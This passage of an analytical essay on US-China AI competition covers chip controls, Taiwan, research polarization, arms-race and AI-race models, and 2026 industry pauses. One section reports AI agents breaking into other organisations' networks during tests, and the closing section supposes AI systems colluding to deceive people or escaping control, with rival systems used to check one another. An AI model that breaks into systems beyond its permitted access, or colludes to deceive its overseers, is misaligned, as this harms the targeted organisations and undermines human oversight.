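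Liberal theory explains the truce fairly well, because both governments drew back from measures that would have hurt their own economies. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* finds the same motive behind the leaders' friendliness in Shenzhen. But the episode also supports Farrell and Newman, since each government used a chokepoint to extract concessions. The restraint was also limited. Fear of losing minerals helped stop the Affiliates Rule, but it didn't stop the rule on remote access.

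This kind of restraint may weaken as each side finds other suppliers. For example, if a new chip control brought the United States 15 units of benefit and Chinese retaliation did it 40 units of harm, the control would be worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation were below 37.5 per cent. If new refineries outside China reduced that harm to 10 units, the control would be worthwhile even if retaliation were certain. The United States has made mineral supply deals with Australia and several Asian countries, though Semafor expected the new supplies to take years. Similarly, China could withhold minerals more freely if Huawei's chips became good enough to replace Nvidia's.

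The truce also gives companies less assurance than it did in November 2025, when they could plan on a pause of about a year. The latest extensions last only two months. Liberal theory gives little reason to worry as long as the volume of trade stays the same, but Copeland's theory gives reason to worry if companies and governments lose confidence that the trade will continue.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is both a chokepoint and the place where a war between the two powers seems most likely to start. A widely quoted estimate, based on 2019 data, puts its share of the world's production of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that includes AI processors, at about nine-tenths. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but it introduces its newest manufacturing processes in Taiwan.

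Some people call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield". They argue that China would hesitate to attack because it would lose chips that its own economy needs, and that the United States would help to defend Taiwan because it would lose even more. American export controls weaken the first part of the argument, since China has less to lose in a war if it already can't buy TSMC's best AI chips. Licensed sales of the H200, which TSMC makes, give China a little more to lose.

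New factories elsewhere could weaken both parts. The table shows how the protection would depend on which bloc could make enough advanced chips without Taiwan.

| Who could do without Taiwan's chips | Chip losses that would deter China | Chip losses that would draw in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bloc | High | High |
| The US-led bloc only | High | Low |
| China only | Low | High |
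| Both blocs | Low | Low |

Taiwan's chip industry would probably protect the island least if China could do without its chips but the United States could not. China could then blockade Taiwan or destroy the factories without losing many chips, and the attack would also set back American AI. Huawei currently makes far too few chips for China to do without Taiwan's. TSMC's factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany are a step towards a different situation, in which China would still have a lot to lose but the United States would have less reason to intervene.

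But China's claim to Taiwan and American support for the island are both older than TSMC, so even in the last row the United States might defend Taiwan for reasons other than chips.

Under Copeland's theory, China might attack because it expects to be permanently excluded from the best chips. The comparison with Japan is weaker here. Unlike a captured oilfield, which can still produce oil, a captured chip factory would soon need Dutch spare parts, Japanese chemicals and American software, which the suppliers would probably withhold. If chips did give China a reason to attack, its aim would more likely be to deny them to the United States than to obtain them.

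### How far the blocs have separated

American and Chinese AI researchers began to drift apart long before the present blocs existed. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) counts how often researchers in each pair of countries wrote papers together or cited one another. It covers about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and 1.2 million other papers that cite them.

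Raw counts can mislead because countries with more researchers tend to have more links with everyone. In 2021, for example, Italian researchers wrote 198 papers with French colleagues and Tunisian researchers only 52. But France accounted for about 15 per cent of Tunisia's international collaborations and only 5 per cent of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore built random networks in which each country kept, on average, the same number of partners and the same total of collaborations or citations. They then calculated a score for each real link:

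*z* = (observed number − expected number) ÷ standard deviation

If the random networks averaged 100 joint papers with a standard deviation of 10, a pair of countries with 80 would score −2. The researchers counted a collaboration as significant if its score averaged more than 2 over the last five years.

American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together over time, but the number fell further and further below what the growth of their research would predict. The same was true of citations. By 2017–2021, the United States had significant collaborations with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had none with each other.

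Other countries only partly followed their alliances. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while France, Japan, Canada, Italy, Israel and the Netherlands moved closer to both. India, Singapore and South Korea moved towards China and away from the United States, yet all three have since signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

The collaboration data end before the chip controls of 2022, so neither the controls nor the blocs could have caused this divergence. The score also measures how surprising a gap is rather than how many joint papers are missing, though two alternative methods gave similar results. The United States and China stayed at peace throughout the period, so a growing distance between their researchers is a weak warning of war.

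The blocs' hardware and software are separating unevenly. DeepSeek's move from CUDA to Huawei's software should make Chinese developers less dependent on American hardware, but Chinese open-weight models still run on Nvidia's processors in the United States. The think tank Chatham House warns that different technical standards and rules could eventually make whole stacks incompatible. The popularity of Chinese models on American platforms suggests this is still some way off.

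Chatham House also expects defence spending to help make the AI industry less concentrated. This spending has reached a level not seen since the early Cold War, and a growing share goes to AI. It could help developers in Europe, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine grow, as Cold War contracts helped Silicon Valley. Governments' desire for trusted suppliers could have the same effect, as could a fall in the value of the big American AI companies. One or two countries might then no longer be able to dominate the industry. The think tank calls these conclusions speculative, and they seem more plausible for military applications than for frontier models, on which American companies spend far more than their rivals.

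### Would separation make peace safer?

Chatham House acknowledges that a wider choice of suppliers would leave governments with less leverage over one another. But it also argues that separate systems could make cyberattacks more tempting, because attackers would worry less about damaging their own side. Its example is NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack on Ukraine by suspected Russian proxies that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide and also harmed Russian-linked organisations. The case shows that an attack can harm the attackers' own side, but it is weaker evidence that fear of such harm restrains them, because they went ahead anyway.

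Separation would also leave each side knowing less about the other's AI. When Chinese companies rent American chips abroad, American officials can get some idea of who is using how much compute from the data centres' records. If the same companies moved the work to Huawei's chips at home, the officials would lose this information. They might then overestimate Chinese progress and be more tempted by the kind of sabotage MAIM threatens. Farrell and Newman describe the panopticon effect as a source of power, but it can also reassure the government that has it.

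Both risks could be smaller than the danger of being cut off from something vital. A gradual separation, in which each side builds substitutes while the other keeps supplying it, would probably be safer than a sudden one. But neither government has much reason to keep supplying its rival during the transition, since it would be giving up leverage.

### What would favour each theory

The next test could come when China's two pauses end on 10 and 27 January 2027. Another extension would fit liberal theory if the two governments agreed to it because they feared losses at home. A better test would compare periods of high and low trade. Liberal theory would be stronger if disputes over Taiwan became calmer as chip and mineral sales grew. It would be weaker if one side started a military confrontation while it still relied heavily on the other.

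Farrell and Newman's theory would gain support if governments kept making threats where they controlled a hub, and if those threats became less effective once the target found another supplier. New American chip controls soon after a large rare-earth refinery opened outside China would fit this pattern. So would further demands for information about who uses American chips.

Copeland's theory is harder to test, because a test requires expectations to change while current trade stays about the same. An example would be an American announcement that all chip sales to China would end in two years. If Chinese forces then increased the pressure on Taiwan, and evidence of the leaders' discussions linked this to the coming ban, the theory would look much stronger. If China instead put more money into Huawei and waited, that would suggest a state with a realistic substitute can expect a cut-off without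 going to war. China has so far responded to the chip controls mainly by building up its own industry and threatening to withhold minerals.

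## Are several blocs more dangerous than two?

The fights over chips and rare earths have had two main sides, but more blocs could form. The European Union might build most of its own AI stack, or the bridge powers might train a frontier model together. Scholars of international relations have argued since the Cold War about whether the world is more dangerous with more than two major powers, and their arguments apply fairly directly to AI blocs.

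### The dispute of 1964

A bipolar world has two powers that far outweigh the rest, and a multipolar world has three or more great powers. In 1964 the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a bipolar world was more stable. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* summarises his reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union could each strike back after a surprise attack, so neither dared to launch one. Each was also strong enough to restrain its own allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

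The same year, Deutsch and Singer took the opposite view in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. They argued that in a world of two camps, every quarrel sets the same states against each other. With more powers, an opponent on one issue can be a partner on the next, so lasting hostility is less likely. Each power also has less attention to spare for a feud with any one rival, because it has more rivals to watch.

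Both sides of this debate can argue from the number of pairs of blocs. A world of *n* blocs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two blocs form one pair, three form three and five form ten. If each pair had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious crisis each year, the chance of at least one crisis in a year would be 1 per cent with two blocs, about 3 per cent with three and almost 10 per cent with five.

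But with *n* blocs, each has *n* − 1 rivals, so a bloc that divides its attention equally can give each rival only 1/(*n* − 1) of it. If a bloc needed to devote at least 30 per cent of its attention to a rival to prepare for war with it, each of four blocs could do so (33 per cent per rival), but each of five could not (25 per cent).

Waltz agreed that powers would divide their attention, but expected them to make more mistakes as a result. This worry applies to AI, because an intelligence service that studies one rival's data centres closely is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack than one that watches four rivals casually.

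Deutsch and Singer thought multipolar systems would also destroy themselves eventually, only more slowly than tight bipolar ones. In a footnote, they left radical changes in weapons out of their analysis, but such changes are the main worry of people who fear a decisive AI advantage.

### Two meanings of "bipolar"

Wayman argues that both sides were partly right, because they were using one word for two things. A system is "power bipolar" if two hostile states are so much stronger than the rest that they can defend themselves without allies. It is "cluster bipolar" if most states belong to one of two hostile camps, with few in between. A system can be one without being the other. In the Second World War, Europe had several great powers in two camps. By the early 1970s, two superpowers still dominated Europe, but trade and looser alliances had begun to make the division between the camps less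 clear.

He tested both ideas on the wars of the major powers between 1816 and 1965. Wars were smaller when two powers held most of the military and economic strength. In the twentieth century, but not the nineteenth, war was more likely when alliances had hardened into two camps. These are correlations from a short list of large wars, so the First World War alone probably affects the result a lot.

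On this evidence, the safest arrangement has two dominant powers and many states with ties to both. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, is a small example. The State Department has drafted a letter telling countries to choose between the two, which would end that dual membership and push the world towards two closed camps.

Wayman's first definition also raises doubt about how bipolar the AI rivalry is. In 1914 Germany's only ally among the European powers was Austria-Hungary. Germany couldn't risk losing it, so it gave Austria-Hungary a "blank check" in its dispute with Serbia and was drawn into the First World War. A power that can do without its allies can leave a reckless one to face the consequences. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute but depends on Taiwan's factories for new chips, so it couldn't easily stay out of a quarrel over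 Taiwan.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, devised a model that combines the number of rivals with the strength of their reactions. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the version for two countries:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

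Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms. *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, *a* and *b* measure how much each country's own arms burden it, and *g* and *h* stand for lasting grievances. Arms settle at a steady level if *ab* is greater than *kl*. If *ab* is smaller, each increase provokes a larger one.

The model extends easily to *n* equal blocs. If *x* is each bloc's effort in AI, such as its spending on chips and research, then:

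d*x*/d*t* = (*n* − 1)*kx* − *ax* + *g*

Effort settles only if *a* is greater than (*n* − 1)*k*. It then stops at *g*/(*a* − (*n* − 1)*k*).

With the invented values *a* = 0.5, *k* = 0.3 and *g* = 10, two blocs settle at an effort of 50 each. Adding a third bloc doubles each one's total reaction to 0.6, which is more than the burden of 0.5, so all three keep expanding. If they start at 50 and *t* is in years, each reaches about 150 after five years and 310 after ten.

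This calculation assumes that a bloc with two rivals reacts to each as strongly as it would to a single rival. If attention is limited, as Deutsch and Singer thought, the bloc might react only half as strongly to each. With *n* blocs, *k* becomes *k*/(*n* − 1), and the number of blocs cancels out of the equation.

| Blocs | Pairs | Total reaction if attention is undivided | Total reaction if attention is divided |
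|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.3: settles at 50 | 0.3: settles at 50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6: runs away | 0.3: settles at 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.2: runs away | 0.3: settles at 50 |

The disagreement is therefore about what happens to *k*, each bloc's reaction to each rival, when a new rival appears. A partial fall can be enough. Three blocs settle if *k* falls from 0.3 to below 0.25, while five settle only if it falls below 0.125.

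### Could the rivals combine?

A government that thinks its rivals might join forces is unlikely to divide its attention between them. In *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, Hunter (1980) finds that three mutually hostile nations arm without limit because each fears an alliance of the other two. If two of them openly ally against the third, the model instead predicts a build-up that lasts until the weaker side approaches parity.

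Before the First World War, Britain planned for a combination of rivals by seeking a fleet as large as the next two largest navies put together. If three equal naval powers all adopted this rule, each would need a fleet twice the size of either rival's, so they could never all meet it.

Each AI bloc would probably fear some alliances among its rivals more than others. Chinese leaders could reasonably expect a European bloc to side with the United States in a crisis, but American leaders have less reason to expect it to side with China. The two largest blocs might also fear a third less than they fear each other.

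Suppose the American and Chinese reactions to each other stay at 0.3, and *m* is the strength of the reaction in both directions between the third bloc and each of them. Spending grows without limit only if *m* is above about 0.22. If *m* is 0.1, spending settles at 75 each for the United States and China, which is 50% more than they would spend without the third bloc, and at 50 for the third bloc. A bloc that built backup servers for its hospitals would probably have a lower *m* than one that announced a plan to compete at the frontier of AI.

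### What the equations leave out

Richardson said his equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith finds limited statistical evidence that real countries follow them steadily. India and Pakistan came closer than most between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

Rising spending on both sides doesn't prove that they are reacting to each other, either. Each side could have its own reasons to spend more, and AI companies certainly do. Microsoft and Google would build data centres to serve their customers even if China had no AI industry. To estimate *k*, a researcher would have to isolate the spending that a bloc added because of a rival's announcement.

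Commercial demand can also lower *a*, the burden of building. A warship is mostly a cost to the country that builds it, but a data centre can earn money. If revenue cut the burden from 0.5 to 0.25, even two blocs would enter a runaway arms race at *k* = 0.3. The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued that military technologies whose returns grow with scale favour whoever already dominates them, and can have both a high and a low steady level of arms. An agreement could then move rivals from the high level to the low one, where they might stay without enforcement.

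No bloc can expand forever, because AI needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) put these limits into a diagram of causes and effects. When a country runs short of electricity, for example, it invests in more, but growth slows until the new supply is ready. Foreign chips, models and workers can postpone the slowdown. Clancy and Naugle therefore expect AI capability to grow fast and then level off, in an S-shaped curve.

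Fear of an adversary makes a country push harder against its limits. The adversary can respond by tightening those limits, for example by attacking data centres or stirring up local opposition to new power lines. A shortage that caps the race can therefore also give each side targets. If a chip shortage held each of the three runaway blocs to an effort of 150, they would reach the cap in about five years. After that, the surest way for one bloc to get ahead would be to take supplies from the others or damage what they had.

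Clancy and Naugle's diagram covers one nation and one adversary, and they have not yet turned it into a simulation. A third bloc added to the diagram would compete for the same chips, so everyone would hit the limits sooner, but it could also supply goods that neither rival would sell to the other.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how carelessly each bloc builds, whereas Richardson's model deals with how much it builds. In the 2013 model, *n* teams compete to make the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

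A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by neglecting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *es* more than letting a rival win. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss are equal when:

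*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

In a second case, every team knows everyone's capability. The best team leads the next by *Δ*. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety. The second team gains from this only if *s* − *Δ* is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which is what it would get by letting the leader win. The leader can therefore be as safe as *s* = *Δ*/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

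In a middle case, a team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). In all three cases *s* has a maximum of 1, which means complete safety. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when *µ* is 2.

| What each team knows | Enmity | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
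| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 0.5 | 19% | 25% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 23% | 32% | 45% |

In this model, extra teams make a disaster more likely, but enmity matters about as much. When everyone's capability is known, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 are only slightly more dangerous than two with an enmity of 1. Several fairly friendly blocs could therefore be nearly as safe as two bitter rivals, and three could be safer.

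However, adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak, or has a rival close behind, has a reason to skip precautions. Published test scores could therefore make a race more dangerous. But governments need information to trust an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make this harder. Inspectors could partly avoid the problem by reporting whether a developer had taken its promised precautions without revealing how capable its AI was.

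### A longer lead or a less bitter race?

The formula *s* = *Δ*/*e* implies that export controls can make a leading bloc less careful even as they extend its lead. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4 on both sides, the leader's safety level is 0.5. If controls lengthen the lead to 0.3 but raise enmity to 0.8, safety falls to about 0.38, because the rival is now much more willing to gamble to avoid losing.

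The formula also suggests that a weak third bloc might matter little. If everyone knows that a European project is two years behind, only the gap between the top two blocs affects the leader's safety. Armstrong and colleagues draw all the teams' capabilities from the same range, so in their model each extra team tends to narrow the gap at the top. Real blocs start from very unequal positions, so the risks they calculated for three or five teams probably overstate the effect of adding a laggard.

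But a bloc can contain several competing teams. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete inside the American bloc, and several Chinese companies compete inside theirs. Two blocs with five careless companies each could be more dangerous than four blocs with one well-supervised project each. An allied joint project like Belfield's would reduce the number of racers without reducing the number of blocs.

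### Pauses and refusals in 2026

Some American companies slowed down in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of that month Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported another pause at OpenAI, which said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

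These pauses show that a company in a race will sometimes slow down alone. This fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team with a comfortable lead can be careful. If the best Chinese models are six to ten months behind, a two-week pause uses up between 5 and 8 per cent of an American company's lead over them. The same pause would use up almost a quarter of its lead over an American competitor two months behind. Both companies also had an immediate reason to stop, because their own systems had broken into other organisations' networks.

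Anthropic's written policy is even closer to the formula. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A pause of several months by a company with a rival just behind it would be the harder test.

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for a collective slowdown. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, though his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. President Trump said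 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

China gives American officials a reason to refuse to slow down. Bessent's view that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models implies that slowing down would itself be unsafe. How good this reason is depends partly on how hostile the blocs are to each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a bloc races, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent and its rival has a 20 per cent chance of finishing first. If it slows down alone, the chance of disaster falls to 10 per cent, but its rival's chance of finishing first rises to 50 per cent. The example assumes that the risk of disaster is the same whoever wins.

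If *e* is the level of enmity, racing is worth 0.8 × (1 − 0.2*e*) and slowing down alone is worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.5*e*). Slowing down alone is better only if *e* is below about 0.34, which means the bloc would have to value a safe Chinese success at least about two-thirds as much as its own. Many American officials would surely value it much less. But if both sides slowed down and the rival's chance of winning stayed at 20 per cent, slowing down would be better at every level of enmity in the model. "China won't stop" is therefore a reasonable objection to a long pause by one bloc, but not to an offer to pause together.

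More blocs would make such an offer harder to carry out. If each were 90 per cent likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all would do so would be 81 per cent with two blocs and 59 per cent with five. Fewer blocs would have to agree if the others were too far behind to overtake them during the pause.

### The case for plurality

In the race model, the danger ends once somebody has built a safe AI. Supporters of having several AI powers worry about what the winner might do next. A government with the only advanced AI could use it to spy on everyone and keep itself in power, and no other state would be strong enough to object. Even a well-meaning winner could make a mistake that nobody else could correct. The order of 12 June took Anthropic's two newest models away from users everywhere but left other companies' models running.

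Several AI systems could also check one another. Two systems of unrelated design are less likely to work together to deceive people, so developers could use one to look for faults in the other's work. If one system escaped control and people could not defeat it alone, their help might still be enough for a trustworthy system to defeat it.

More systems also mean more chances for one to go wrong, which is the weak point of this argument. The table assumes that each bloc's AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing dangerously.

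| Blocs | At least one AI fails | Every AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

If one failure is enough to ruin everyone, the first column of percentages matters and fewer blocs are better. If the working systems can contain a faulty one, the second column matters and more blocs are better. The answer may differ by threat. Good defensive AI might stop an attack on a power grid in time, but it would have more trouble containing an engineered virus that had already spread to several countries.

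The failures may not be independent, either. Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, and companies everywhere use similar methods, so the same hidden fault could appear in several blocs. If half of each system's 10 per cent risk came from a fault they all shared, the chance of all five failing would be about 5 per cent instead of 0.001 per cent. Countries that adapt the same open-weight model may gain independence from a supplier's government without doing much to reduce the risk that their systems fail together. A sovereign bloc with its own research methods would reduce that risk more.

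The political argument for having more than two blocs is that a third could side with the weaker of the other two and keep either from dominating. A puzzle about three duellists suggests how a weak party might also survive between two strong ones. A, B and C each have one bullet, never miss and shoot in that order. If A shoots either opponent, the other shoots A. If A fires into the air, C is the only remaining threat to B, so B shoots C, and both A and B live.

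A middle-power bloc that kept a fallback but didn't try to reach the frontier would be in a similar position to A. The strategy works only if B values its own survival more than A's destruction. In models of a longer three-way war where each side also values destroying its opponents, all three are destroyed unless one can beat the other two together.

A single bloc could get some of the benefits of having several blocs by paying for several independent laboratories, or by relying on many specialised systems instead of one general one. This would provide second opinions and reduce the damage from a single fault without creating new pairs of hostile governments. But all the laboratories would still answer to the same bloc leader, so they would offer much less protection against that leader abusing power.
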